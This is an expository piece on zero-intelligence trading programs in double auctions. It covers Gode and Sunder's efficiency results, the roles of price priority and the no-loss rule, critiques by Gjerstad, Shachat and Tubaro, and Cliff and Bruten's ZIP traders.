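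Random traders resemble people in some respects. Ladley describes a study in which Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman compared three models with the behavior of students in double auctions. The ZI model did well at explaining the order in which traders made deals, and the outcomes when the students were inexperienced. A model of fully rational traders did better in some other respects, but none of the three adequately explained how prices form. ZI-C is also still used as a model trader. Cliff (2022), in *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, built a family of trading programs around it, with a single setting that controls how readily a trader trades. When the setting is zero, the program is identical to ZI-C.

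## How the auction's rules produce the efficiency

Gode and Sunder next made a comparison missing from their 1993 experiment by keeping the ZI-C traders and working out how much each of the auction's rules adds to efficiency. They used a smaller market so that they could calculate its outcome. The first results circulated in Sunder's working paper, *Lower Bounds for Efficiency of Surplus Extraction in Double Auctions* (1992), which he and Gode published together a year later. Gode and Sunder's *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997) then offered a general explanation of why double auctions are efficient even with untrained traders. The explanation is based on rules that an outsider can observe, such as who may quote and whose quote has priority. Explanations based on traders' strategies are harder to test because those strategies are private.

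### Three ways to lose surplus

A market can fall short of the largest possible surplus in three ways, and the six traders of the opening example can illustrate all of them:

- Traders make a losing trade. If the buyer with value 4 buys from the seller with cost 9, the market loses 5.
- Traders miss a profitable trade. If the buyer with value 8 and the seller with cost 5 never agree on a price, the market forgoes 3.
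- An extramarginal trader displaces an intramarginal one. If the buyer with value 4 gets a unit that would otherwise have gone to the buyer with value 8, the market loses 4.

The no-loss rule eliminates losing trades. Sunder notes that this requires more than the freedom to refuse an offer, because traders must also know not to pay more than a unit is worth to them or sell it for less than it costs them. He and Gode assumed that traders have both. The remaining sources of lost surplus are missed trades and displacement, and how much surplus is lost to them depends on the auction.

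### Repeated quotes and missed trades

Suppose a market has one buyer with value 1 and one seller with cost 0, and prices run from 0 to 1. Both are ZI-C traders, so the bid and the ask are each equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The bid is as likely to be above the ask as below it, so they trade with probability 1/2. If the market closed after one round of quotes, it would realize half the surplus on average, even though neither trader would lose money at any price in the range.

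If they fail to trade, they can quote again. When old quotes lapse after each round, the chance that they still haven't traded halves every time, so the probability of a trade within k rounds is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

This is 75 percent after two rounds and 97 percent after five.

*Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder, 2003) describes an auction in which the best bid and the best ask stay in force when a round ends without a trade. The two traders then fail to trade within k rounds only if all k bids are lower than all k asks. The chance of a trade is 5/6 within two rounds and 19/20 within three, compared with 3/4 and 7/8 when quotes lapse after each round.

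Traders who have less to gain from each other need many more rounds to trade. Suppose that in the six-trader market, where the highest permitted price is 12, the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 2 have already traded. The buyer with value 8 now bids between 0 and 8, and the seller with cost 5 asks between 5 and 12. Their quotes cross in 8 percent of rounds. If quotes lapse after each round, the chance of a trade is 57 percent within ten rounds and 98 percent within fifty.

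The 1993 programs could quote repeatedly for 30 seconds. LiCalzi and colleagues could not determine how many turns each program got, but with only twelve traders and fast computers, it was probably a large number. People need fewer turns because they can respond to each other's quotes. Human traders usually narrow the gap between bid and ask step by step, whereas ZI-C traders often trade by chance, with quotes that overlap by a wide margin.

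### Price priority and displacement

Once traders have enough time to complete every profitable trade, displacement is the only remaining source of loss. More rounds don't remove it, because an extramarginal buyer who has taken a unit keeps it.

The simplest case again has a seller with cost 0 and a buyer with value 1, but now n other buyers also want the unit, and each values it at b, which is less than 1. The largest possible surplus is 1. If one of the other buyers gets the unit, the surplus is b and the loss is 1 − b.

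Suppose first that the seller must accept the earliest bid. Every buyer is equally likely to be first, so the probability of displacement is n/(n + 1). With many extramarginal buyers, one of them almost always gets the unit, and efficiency is close to b. If b is 0.1, the market realizes about 10 percent of the possible surplus, even though all the traders obey the no-loss rule.

Now suppose that each buyer submits one bid and the highest bidder gets the unit at the price bid. The buyer with value 1 bids between 0 and 1, and the others bid between 0 and b. If there are many others, the highest of their bids is almost certain to be very close to b. The buyer with value 1 therefore loses the unit when its own bid is below b, which happens with probability b. The expected loss is the probability of displacement times its cost:

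$$b\,(1-b).$$

The expected loss of efficiency is largest when b is 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so expected efficiency is at least 75 percent regardless of how many extramarginal buyers there are or what the unit is worth to them.

With a limited number of extramarginal buyers, the probability of displacement is

$$b\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

Giving priority to the highest bid multiplies the lottery's probability of displacement by b, so extramarginal buyers win the unit less often when it is worth less to them. With one such buyer, the expected loss is at most 1/8.

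The bound holds because displacement becomes more likely as the surplus it wastes shrinks. When b is 0.1, displacement wastes 90 percent of the surplus but happens only 10 percent of the time, and when b is 0.9, those percentages are reversed. This trade-off exists only at the level of the market, and it comes from ranking bids that have different upper limits. No trader in this market weighs a better price against a smaller chance of trading, as a profit-maximizing bidder would.

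The values and costs of extramarginal traders matter a great deal in these markets because they determine how often displacement happens and how much surplus is lost when it does. Economists often ignore them, and they don't affect the largest possible surplus.

Price priority only works if bids are binding. If buyers could win and then back out, a buyer with value 0.1 could safely bid 0.9, so a high bid would no longer show that the bidder valued the unit highly. Sunder therefore treats binding quotes and price priority as a pair, which he describes as a price system in its most basic form and credits with raising the lower bound on efficiency from zero to 75 percent.

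### Asks as well as bids

In a double auction, the seller also quotes a price. Gode and Sunder analyzed a synchronized version, in which all traders submit quotes before anyone trades. If the highest bid is at least as high as the lowest ask, the two traders who made those quotes trade with each other. Otherwise, the best quotes stand and everyone quotes again. To trade, an extramarginal buyer now has to outbid the intramarginal buyer and meet the seller's ask. Gode and Sunder calculated that this raises the lower bound on expected efficiency to about 81 percent.

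An example with many extramarginal buyers of value 0.5 shows why the second condition helps. In each round, their highest bid is very close to 0.5. The intramarginal buyer's bid is equally likely to be above or below 0.5, and so is the seller's ask, which gives four equally likely cases:

| Intramarginal bid | Ask | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Intramarginal buyer gets the unit, now or later |
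| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Intramarginal buyer gets the unit now |
| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Extramarginal buyer gets the unit |
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | No trade, and everyone quotes again |

Once the intramarginal buyer has bid more than 0.5, the others can't beat that bid, so this buyer is sure to get the unit eventually. If we ignore rounds that decide nothing, another buyer displaces this one in one case out of three. This reduces the surplus by 0.5, so the expected loss is 1/6 and efficiency is 83 percent, compared with 75 percent when only buyers quote.

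The same reasoning for any b gives an expected loss of

$$\frac{b^2(1-b)}{1-b+b^2},$$

which peaks at about 0.19 when b is about 0.64. The worst case is therefore an efficiency of about 81 percent, which agrees with the published bound. This calculation is a check on one kind of market and not a proof of the bound, because it leaves out extramarginal sellers. Gode and Sunder's model included them as well, in unlimited numbers.

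For three values of b, expected efficiency with many extramarginal buyers is:

| Value of the extramarginal buyers | First bid wins | Highest bid wins | Synchronized double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 91% | 91% |

Most of the improvement comes from price priority. Letting the seller quote adds at most 8 points in these cases, and almost nothing when the extramarginal buyers value the unit nearly as much as the intramarginal buyer does.

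The 1993 experiment used a continuous auction, which is less favorable to efficiency than a synchronized one because a trade happens as soon as two quotes cross. If many extramarginal buyers value the unit at 0.5, some will almost certainly have bid close to 0.5 by the time the seller quotes. Half the time, the seller's turn comes before the intramarginal buyer's. If the ask is then below 0.5, the unit goes to an extramarginal buyer before the intramarginal buyer can bid in that round. Expected efficiency falls from 83 to 75 percent. Sunder concludes that collecting quotes before matching them generally makes price priority more effective. He suggests that people may still prefer continuous auctions in some settings because they reveal prices sooner.

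### Why actual markets beat the bounds

The bounds describe the worst case, with a single unit to allocate and unlimited competition from extramarginal traders. ZI-C traders do much better in more ordinary markets. Gode and Sunder simulated a continuous auction with the values and costs that Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams had used in experiments with people. With four buyers and four sellers who each had five or six units, efficiency averaged 99.9 percent over 100 periods.

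As in the 1993 experiment, traders had to trade their most profitable units first. Gode and Sunder tested this restriction by giving each unit to a separate trader, so that all the extramarginal units were available from the start. Efficiency fell to 98.1 percent. It fell further, to 97.4 percent, when they added four extramarginal buyers and four extramarginal sellers with less favorable values and costs. So the restriction helped, but removing it lowered efficiency by less than 2 percentage points in this market.

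These markets differ in how much surplus could be lost. If every unit had been traded, efficiency would have been 88 percent with the original units but only 56 percent with the added ones. The larger market's average of 97.4 percent is more impressive than the smaller market's 98.1 percent because the auction prevented nearly all of a much larger potential loss.

Part of the reason is that most of the extramarginal units had values or costs close to the equilibrium price, so displacement reduced surplus only slightly. A displaced buyer can also sometimes still buy from an extramarginal seller. Suppose that in the six-trader market the most expensive seller has a cost of 6 instead of 9, and the buyer with value 4 displaces the buyer with value 8. The displaced buyer can then buy from the seller with cost 6, which recovers 2 of the 4 units of surplus lost to the displacement. But extramarginal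 sellers can also reduce surplus by displacing sellers with lower costs.

### Price ceilings as a test

If price priority matters as much as these calculations suggest, efficiency should fall when something interferes with it. Price ceilings can test this. In laboratory markets with people, ceilings above the equilibrium price initially pushed prices down, although economic theory predicts that they will have no effect because nobody needs to trade at a price that high. Gode and Sunder imposed ceilings on ZI-C traders, who cannot change their strategy in response, to find out how much of this effect comes from the rules alone.

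One of Gode and Sunder's markets had a seller with cost 0 and two buyers, with values of 1 and 0.4. Any price between 0.4 and 1 is an equilibrium price. Efficiency averaged about 91 percent over 500 simulations. Gode and Sunder then had the market reject every quote above a ceiling. As they lowered the ceiling from 1 to 0.4, efficiency dropped to about 55 percent, although an equilibrium price was available throughout.

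At a ceiling of 0.4, the market rejects 60 percent of the bids from the buyer with value 1 and none of those from the other buyer. The bids that remain are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 for both buyers, so neither tends to outbid the other. The buyer with value 1 makes only 0.4 valid bids for each one that its rival makes, and should get the unit about 0.4/1.4, or 29 percent, of the time. Expected efficiency is then

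$$0.29 \times 1 + 0.71 \times 0.4 \approx 0.57,$$

which is close to the simulated figure. The ceiling has removed exactly those bids that would have distinguished the better buyer from the worse one.

Gode and Sunder also tried a milder version, in which the market lowers an excessive bid to the ceiling instead of rejecting it. Efficiency then stayed at about 91 percent for ceilings as low as 0.4. With a ceiling of 0.6, the market lowers a bid of 0.9 to 0.6, which still beats anything the buyer with value 0.4 can bid. The traders, their values and the ceiling were the same in both versions, so the difference in how the market handled invalid bids changed efficiency by up to 35 points.

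A ceiling can also raise efficiency. Another of Gode and Sunder's markets had one buyer, with value 1, and two sellers, with costs of 0 and 0.6. Efficiency was again about 91 percent without a ceiling, but it rose toward 100 percent as the ceiling approached 0.6, because the ceiling shut out the higher-cost seller. Restrictions on quotes can therefore raise or lower efficiency, depending on whether they make it harder or easier for extramarginal traders to trade, so the results don't support a general preference for fewer restrictions.

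The rule for setting the price of a trade, by contrast, makes no difference to the efficiency of ZI-C markets. In *Reducing Price Fluctuation in Continuous Double Auctions*, Niu, Cai and colleagues (2006) ran 400 simulations of ten buyers and ten sellers trading over ten days. In one version, each trade was priced halfway between the bid and the ask. In the other, the price was the average of the bids and asks in the four most recent matches. Averaging over four matches reduced the typical distance of prices from equilibrium from 15.6 to 12.2 percent of the equilibrium price, but efficiency was 95.7 percent in both versions.

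One would expect the pricing rule to have little effect on efficiency, because the price only divides the surplus and ZI-C traders don't respond to it. A price that averages in earlier quotes can even exceed the current buyer's value, but the seller gains whatever the buyer loses. The pricing rule could matter more with people, who learn from prices and might stop trading after a loss.

### What happens when traders get only one turn

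When a trade cancels all the other quotes, as in the 1993 experiment, the traders who had made those quotes return to the queue and draw new random prices. If traders take turns and quotes aren't canceled, a trader who has already quoted might never get to quote again.

LiCalzi and colleagues ran their markets of 200 ZI-C traders, whose values and costs lay between 0 and 1, both with and without cancellation. In one version, every trade cleared the book, as traders call the list of standing quotes. In the other, quotes stayed on the book until the session ended, and each trader acted only once. Over 500 runs, mean efficiency was:

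| Rule | Mean efficiency | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every trade clears the book | 0.910 | 0.759 | 0.978 |
| Quotes stay and each trader acts once | 0.497 | 0.246 | 0.684 |

The worst run with clearing was better than the best run without it. LiCalzi and colleagues found similar effects in markets with 40 and 1,000 traders.

In both versions, the traders obeyed the no-loss rule and the better quote had priority. But a single random quote is usually a poor one. The equilibrium price in such a market is around 0.5. A buyer with value 0.8 bids more than 0.5 only three times in eight, and a buyer with value 0.6 does so one time in six. Lower bids can succeed if a seller happens to ask very little, but many intramarginal buyers will bid too low, and their bids will stay unfilled for the rest of the session. With ten turns each, the chance of bidding more than 0.5 at least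 once would be 99 percent for the first buyer and 84 percent for the second.

LiCalzi and colleagues call it unrealistic and unpalatable for real exchanges to throw away their books, since a book exists to keep earlier orders available to later traders. Their comparison is also weak grounds for doing so, because it changed both how long quotes last and how many turns traders get. On a real exchange, traders can replace a quote while it stands. In the version without clearing they could not, so its low efficiency mainly shows how badly random traders do when they cannot revise a quote, and is weaker evidence about the effect of standing quotes themselves.

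LiCalzi and colleagues later tested partial-clearing rules, and the results fit this reading. One family of rules clears the book with a set probability after each trade, and the other uses a price band around the best quotes. Several partial-clearing rules were about as efficient as clearing the book every time, if the clearing rate was well chosen. The best rules from the two families were similarly efficient.

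The price band did better on three other measures: the average gap between the best bid and the best ask, the share of quotes canceled, and "traders' protection", LiCalzi and colleagues' term for how well a market helps traders earn the profit they would have made at the equilibrium price. They caution that they tested the rules only on ZI-C traders. People can time their quotes and learn from the order book, so a rule that is best for random traders may not be best for them.

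### Which part of the structure does the work

Gode and Sunder credited the efficiency of double auctions to "structure", a bundle of rules that are not equally important. Repeated quoting matters a great deal, since ZI-C traders lose about half of the surplus without it, both in the two-trader model and in the market of 200. Price priority, backed by binding quotes, matters just as much, because repeated quoting can't stop an extramarginal buyer from getting the unit first. Allowing both sides to quote and collecting quotes before matching them raise efficiency by smaller amounts. The rule that sets the price adds nothing, as long as the traders ignore it.

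But price priority raises efficiency only when traders also obey the no-loss rule. In the earlier auction with one buyer of value 1 and many buyers of value 0.1, efficiency is about 10 percent when the first bid wins, whether or not the buyers obey the no-loss rule. It is still about 10 percent when the highest bid wins but the buyers are ZI-U traders, because they bid anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of their values, so each is equally likely to bid highest. When the highest bid wins and the buyers obey the no-loss rule, efficiency rises to 91 percent.

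In this auction, neither rule achieves anything alone, so the gain of 81 points cannot sensibly be divided between them. Price priority selects the highest bid, but only the no-loss rule makes high bids more likely to come from buyers with high values. The 1993 markets were less extreme, since ZI-U traders realized 78 percent of the surplus without the no-loss rule. The rule added 20 points there, but that gain cannot be credited to the rule alone because it depended on an auction that ranked the quotes.

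## Whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market or to the traders

Gode and Sunder treated the no-loss rule as part of the market, on the grounds that traders who traded at a loss could not settle their accounts. On this view, ZI-C traders are no more rational than ZI-U traders but work under stricter supervision. In a Purdue University working paper of August 2007, Gjerstad and Shachat objected that no real market could enforce such a rule, so it must describe the traders. They published the paper in the journal *Nonlinear Dynamics, Psychology, and Life Sciences* in October 2021. *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments* (2002), also by Gjerstad and Shachat, already contained much of the argument.

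### Money and value

Suppose a buyer has an amount of money M, values a unit at v and bids b. The organizers of a market have good reason to require that

$$b \le M,$$

because a buyer who bids more might be unable to pay. But the rule for ZI-C buyers is

$$b \le v.$$

A budget limit would enforce the no-loss rule only if no buyer came to the market with more money than the unit was worth to them. Gjerstad and Shachat call that restriction "entirely unnatural".

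Suppose the buyer with value 4 in the opening example arrives with 10. The organizers can ask for a deposit and reject any bid above 10. A bid of 7 passes this check, but a buyer who pays 7 ends up 3 worse off. To block the bid, the organizers would have to know that the unit is worth only 4 to this buyer. As Gjerstad and Shachat point out, the organizers would have to question buyers about their values, search them for money beyond those values and confiscate it. A buyer could still evade the rule by overstating the value.

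The settlement argument looks even weaker for sellers. A seller who already owns a unit can deliver it at any price. If the seller with cost 9 accepts 3, the seller loses 6, but both sides can still complete the trade.

The argument can be rescued, though, if traders have no money of their own, because the no-loss rule is then the same as the settlement rule. In the 1989 classroom session, sellers incurred the cost of a unit only when they sold it. If the seller with cost 9 has to pay someone else 9 to produce the unit and has no other money, a price of 3 leaves 6 unpaid. Similarly, a buyer who starts with nothing and must pay the seller out of what the experimenter gives for the unit cannot settle a trade at a price above the unit's value.

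The market can enforce the no-loss rule only in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows every value and cost. In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro (2009) argues that Gode and Sunder acted as a perfectly informed central authority, which free markets do not have. Treating the rule as part of the market also fails once traders have reserves. Tubaro mentions a 1987 auction experiment in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin gave each bidder a starting balance, added gains, subtracted losses, and stopped anyone whose balance reached zero from bidding. This is a true settlement rule, and it allows losses as long as the bidder can cover them.

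The difference between money and value is clearer when a buyer wants several units. One buyer in Gjerstad and Shachat's 2002 paper values four units at 8, 6, 4 and 2, and has 20 in money, the sum of those values. If money were the only limit, this buyer could bid up to 20 for the first unit, which is worth 8. With every bid from 0 to 20 equally likely, 60 percent of bids would be above 8, and the buyer would behave much like a ZI-U trader. Turning it into a ZI-C trader requires capping its bid at 8 for the first unit, 6 for the second, and so on, which a single budget can't do. This argument applies to the original 1993 experiment, because traders in those markets could have several units. Gjerstad and Shachat present it as an extension because they describe the 1993 traders as having one unit each.

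### A rule about utility

Gjerstad and Shachat call the no-loss rule individual rationality rather than a budget constraint. They take the term from *Games and Decisions* (1957) by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Traders are individually rational in this sense if they attempt only trades that do not lower their utility. They don't have to look for the best trade or accept every good one.

To show that the two conditions are the same, Gjerstad and Shachat give each trader a quasilinear utility function. Leaving out a constant that makes no difference, a buyer with x in money and y units has utility

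$$u(x, y) = x + r(y),$$

where r(y) is the total value of the units. For the buyer with values 8, 6, 4 and 2, r(1) is 8, r(2) is 14 and r(3) is 18. The function is called quasilinear because money simply adds to utility, so a unit is worth the same to a buyer who has a lot of money as to one who has little.

If a buyer pays b for a unit worth v, utility changes from x + r(y) to x − b + r(y) + v. It does not fall as long as

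$$b \le v,$$

which is the rule for ZI-C buyers. A seller who gives up a unit with cost c for a price a gains a and loses c, so utility does not fall as long as a ≥ c, which is the rule for ZI-C sellers. The amount of money x cancels out. A budget constraint depends on how much money buyers have and not on what the unit is worth to them, whereas the opposite is true of the no-loss rule.

For example, suppose the buyer with 20 in money can buy any number of units at 5 each. The buyer's utility rises from 20 to 23 with the first unit and to 24 with the second, but falls back to 23 with the third. Because the buyer can afford the third unit, a market that required only payment would allow the purchase, but an individually rational buyer would refuse it.

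Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that ZI-C traders do seek profits, contrary to Gode and Sunder's description. This uses "seek" too loosely, because ZI-C traders avoid losses but don't try to find gains. A ZI-C buyer with value 10 may bid 2 when a seller is asking 3, and so miss a profit of 7. It may then bid 9.50 and buy from another seller at 9, for a profit of 1.

Tubaro agrees that the rule is not a budget constraint and proposes calling it "trade-at-no-utility-loss". But she objects that Gjerstad and Shachat derive each buyer's demand by maximizing the utility function, which assumes perfect rationality from the start. She points instead to Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about demand in 1844 and treated a buyer's value as the most that the buyer would ever pay. His buyers avoid paying more than this but do not try to maximize their gains. Her objection counts against treating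 anyone who has a value as a maximizer. The two conditions are still equivalent, because comparing utility before and after a single trade requires no maximization.

Tubaro also finds rationality in the requirement that traders deal in their most profitable units first, because people who do this can rank their needs and act on the ranking. In one of Dupuit's examples, a household uses its first water for personal needs, further amounts for cleaning, the garden and a pond, and the last 80 of its 100 hectoliters for a fountain. When a tax raises the price of a hectoliter from 1 franc to 5, the household gives up the fountain. A household that chose at random might keep the fountain and go without water for personal needs. However, this kind of rationality contributes much less to efficiency than the no-loss rule, since efficiency barely fell when Gode and Sunder removed the ordering requirement.

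### The B-process

Gjerstad and Shachat also argue that the efficiency of ZI-C markets should not have surprised economists, who already had a theorem about traders of this kind. In *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process*, Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975) designed the B process, named for its use of bidding. In each round, participants propose trades at random from those that they can carry out and that would not lower their utility. If what some participants offer to give up equals what others ask to receive, these participants trade. The next round starts from the new holdings. Under certain conditions, the process leads to a Pareto efficient allocation with probability one.

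The proof relies on two facts. No trade lowers anyone's utility, so the participants never lose what they have gained. And from any allocation that is not already close to efficient, the next round has at least some fixed probability g of leading close to an efficient one. The probability that the process has not come close within t rounds is therefore at most

$$(1-g)^t.$$

If g is 1 percent, this is below 1 percent after 500 rounds. The theorem does not require g to be large, so the process can be very slow.

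The main condition is that trades do not affect third parties, meaning there are no externalities. If people only exchange divisible goods, it is enough that they always prefer more of each good and that their utility functions have no sudden jumps. Hurwicz and colleagues show that the process also works in some settings where ordinary competitive markets often fail.

However, willingness to trade is not always enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, one trader has a unit of a good, the other has nothing, and both would be best off if the first handed over half a unit. There is a second good, but neither trader has any. The possible trades form a two-dimensional space, and the proposals in which the first trader gives something away all lie on a single line in it. A random draw has zero probability of landing on that line, so the two never make a trade that both want.

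Unlike the 1993 auction, the B-process allows resale. If the buyer with value 4 gets a unit ahead of the buyer with value 8, the two can still trade at any price between 4 and 8. Their random proposals will eventually match, and the trade will recover the lost surplus.

Gjerstad and Shachat present the 1993 result as a special case of the B-process and conclude in the published paper that individual rationality is "both necessary and sufficient" for reaching a Pareto efficient allocation. In their 2002 paper, they acknowledge that a ban on resale can leave the market with an inefficient allocation, which contradicts the claim that individual rationality is sufficient.

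The 2002 paper also shows that trading one unit at a time can block trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller has two matching chairs, worth 10 to the seller as a pair and nothing separately. A buyer doesn't care whether the chairs match and values each at 6. They could agree on a price between 10 and 12 for both chairs. But if each sale is for a single unit, they never trade, because the seller would lose 10 by giving up the first chair and the buyer would pay at most 6 for it. The B-process has no such limit on quantity.

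Individual rationality is not necessary for full efficiency either. Suppose, among the six traders, the buyer with value 8 pays 9 to the seller with cost 2, and the buyer with value 10 buys from the seller with cost 5. The first buyer loses 1, but the two trades still produce the full surplus of 11.

The 1993 traders therefore behaved like participants in the B-process, but their market lacked the resale that the theorem relies on. The two procedures reach high efficiency differently. The B-process gives no priority to better offers but lets people correct mistakes for as long as it takes, whereas the double auction makes costly mistakes unlikely by giving priority to the best quotes. The theorem shows that traders who refuse losses can achieve a great deal without any other skill. It does not explain why ZI-C traders realized nearly all the surplus when they could not correct their mistakes,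 so Gode and Sunder were right to look for an explanation in the auction's rules.

### How little the rule asks of a trader

In his later account, Sunder concedes part of Gjerstad and Shachat's case, though he does not respond to them by name. He calls the no-loss conditions a weak form of individual rationality, whereas he and Gode had earlier written of "individual irrationality". But he maintains that the conditions are so weak as to be "almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints" that markets impose.

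This claim is true only for traders without reserves if it is about who could enforce the rule, but it is much stronger if it is about how little the rule demands, since a trader who follows it only needs to compare a price with one number. Sunder's revised conclusion is that a weak pursuit of self-interest may be enough for efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat's argument does not refute this, and their appeal to the B-process supports it.

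Gode and Sunder offered another defense in 1997, arguing that trading rules develop out of many people's choices over time, so a market can contain rationality that its current traders lack. Tubaro replies that rules work only if people continue to follow them, so the rationality of the rules and that of the traders operate together.

The no-loss rule is particularly hard to transfer from traders to institutions because someone has to know each trader's values. A company could tell a purchasing clerk never to pay more than 8 for a unit, and the clerk could then bid at random up to 8 without knowing why that is the limit. The rule would come from the company, which had worked out what a unit was worth to it, and not from the clerk or the auction. In the 1993 experiment, Gode and Sunder filled the company's role by assigning the programs their values and costs.

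Outside the laboratory, working out what a good is worth to you can be the hard part of trading. Tubaro notes that what people will pay for one good depends on their income and on the prices of other goods. For example, when a poor harvest raises the price of coffee, people become willing to pay more for tea. Because the programs received fixed values, the experiment does not show how much intelligence it takes to work them out.

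The traders in the 1993 market were not rational in the sense of optimizing or choosing coherently. In otherwise identical situations, a ZI-C buyer with value 10 may fail to buy at 3 one day and buy at 9 the next. No utility function that ranks more money above less can explain both choices. But the traders did have a standard for judging trades. Each buyer had a fixed value and never paid more than that, and each seller had a fixed cost and never sold for less.

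This standard protects ZI-C traders from money pumps. Even if they could resell, no trade they accepted would lower their utility, so no series of trades could return them to their original holdings with less money. ZI-U traders have no such protection, so if they could resell, they might buy a unit at 9, sell it at 3, and repeat this until their money ran out.

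## Markets in which random traders miss the equilibrium price

The no-loss rule and the rules of the double auction together make ZI-C markets efficient. Gode and Sunder claimed that these rules also bring prices to equilibrium, with ZI-C prices converging by the end of a period "almost as precisely" as prices in markets with people. This claim is surprising, since ZI-C traders pay no attention to prices, and it has held up much less well than the claim about efficiency.

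### The Marshallian path

The range of ZI-C prices tends to narrow within a period because the traders who could trade at extreme prices tend to leave early. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) illustrates this with a market in which the six highest values are 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and the six lowest costs are 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The next buyer has a value of 50 and the next seller a cost of 60, so the equilibrium is six trades at a price between 55 and 60.

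Suppose that the buyer with the highest remaining value always trades with the seller with the lowest remaining cost. Economists call this order of trading the Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall. It gives the following trades:

| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Possible prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 30 | 30 to 140 |
| 2 | 125 | 35 | 35 to 125 |
| 3 | 110 | 40 | 40 to 110 |
| 4 | 95 | 45 | 45 to 95 |
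| 5 | 80 | 50 | 50 to 80 |
| 6 | 65 | 55 | 55 to 65 |

Even if every price is a random draw from its range, the sixth will be close to equilibrium.

ZI-C traders follow this path only roughly. When the ask is 60, the buyer with value 140 bids enough to trade 57 percent of the time and the buyer with value 65 only 8 percent of the time, so buyers with high values usually trade first. When Brewer and colleagues simulated 1,000 periods of this market, the standard deviation of prices was 23 for all trades but 12 for the last trade of each period.

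However, the last price averaged 52.6, below the equilibrium range, and many periods ended with a trade in the 40s. A likely reason is that extramarginal traders displaced others. The programs made about seven trades per period instead of six, so extramarginal traders often took part. If a seller with cost 70 sells early to a buyer with a high value, a seller with a low cost may be left to sell to the buyer with value 50 or 45.

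### When the average price is wrong

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that average ZI-C prices can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the gap can be predicted from the probabilities of different quotes.

Ruijgrok (2012), in *A single-item continuous double auction game*, derived formulas that make such predictions easy for the first trade. Suppose that the next quote is always equally likely to come from a buyer or a seller. Let A(t) be the probability that an ask is t or lower, and B(t) the probability that a bid is t or higher. His formulas then imply that

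$$P(\text{price} \le t) = \frac{A(t)}{A(t)+B(t)}.$$

The formula is the probability that an ask of t or lower arrives before a bid of t or higher. Until one of them arrives, all bids are below t and all asks are above it, so nobody trades. If the ask arrives first, the next trade must be at t or lower, because any bid of t or higher would accept that ask. If the bid arrives first, the next trade must similarly be at t or higher.

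Now consider a market with a flat supply curve, in which every seller has a cost of 5. Every buyer has a value of 10, the highest permitted price is 10, and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is 5, since at any higher price all the sellers want to sell and some of them can't. Bids are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and asks from 5 to 10, so for prices from 5 to 10

$$P(\text{price} \le t) = \frac{(t-5)/5}{(t-5)/5 + (10-t)/10} = 2 - \frac{10}{t}.$$

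The average price is 10 ln 2, or about 6.93. The range of prices doesn't narrow during the period either. After a buyer and a seller trade and leave, the remaining traders are just like them, so the next price has the same distribution as the last.

If buyers outnumber sellers instead, the equilibrium price rises from 5 to 10, but the average ZI-C price is still 6.93. Raising the highest permitted price from 10 to 20 doesn't affect the equilibrium, but it makes the sellers ask for more and raises the average to about 7.84. ZI-C prices therefore depend on an arbitrary setting of the experiment, but not on whether there are more buyers or more sellers.

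When supply is flat and the equilibrium price equals the sellers' cost, the no-loss rule prevents trades below equilibrium, so the average price is too high unless every trade is at equilibrium. People also struggled in Smith's test of such a market, where every seller had a cost of $3.10, but they reached the equilibrium price once he paid them real money.

The average price equals the equilibrium price when errors above and below it cancel. If values and costs are both spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 10 is again the highest permitted price, then for every buyer with value v there is a seller with cost 10 − v. A first price of 7 is therefore as likely as a first price of 3, and the average is 5, the equilibrium price. Random traders in such a market appear to have found the equilibrium.

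Cliff and Bruten concluded that Gode and Sunder's results were "artefacts of their experimental regime". That is a fair criticism of the claim about prices but not of the claim about efficiency, which doesn't depend on symmetry.

### Traders with a profit margin

Cliff and Bruten then asked how much intelligence traders need to find the equilibrium price. They designed a program called ZIP, for "zero-intelligence plus", which starts with a random profit margin and adjusts it in response to what happens in the market. Cliff (2006), in *ZIP60*, sets out the rule. A seller with cost c and margin m asks

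$$p = c\,(1+m),$$

and a buyer with value v bids v(1 − m). After each quote, the trader picks a target price τ close to that quote and moves its own price part of the way there:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \beta\,(\tau - p).$$

The learning rate β determines how far a trader's margin moves. A momentum setting carries over part of the previous adjustment, so that one unusual quote has less effect. Broadly, a seller raises its margin when a trade occurs above its own price, and lowers the margin when it still has a unit to sell and others are trading at or asking for a lower price. Buyers do the reverse.

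Suppose a seller with a cost of 5 and a margin of 60 percent asks 8, and then sees another seller trade at 6. If its target is 6 and its learning rate is 0.3, it lowers its price to 7.40, which reduces its margin to 48 percent. After another trade at 6, it lowers its price to 6.98. The price never falls below 5, because ZIP traders also obey the no-loss rule.

In the flat-supply market, some sellers always fail to sell, so they keep cutting their margins and the price moves toward 5. If buyers outnumber sellers, the buyers who fail to buy raise their bids. A few lines of arithmetic can produce these reactions, which Kirzner believed required purposeful people.

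Cliff and Bruten found that markets of ZIP traders behaved significantly more like markets of people than ZI-C markets did. They concluded that traders need slightly more intelligence to reach equilibrium than had been thought. The increase is slight for each trader, but someone has to choose eight numbers to set up a market of ZIP traders. Cliff recalls that these were educated guesses at first, and that he later used an automated search to find better ones.

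### Replacing every value and cost

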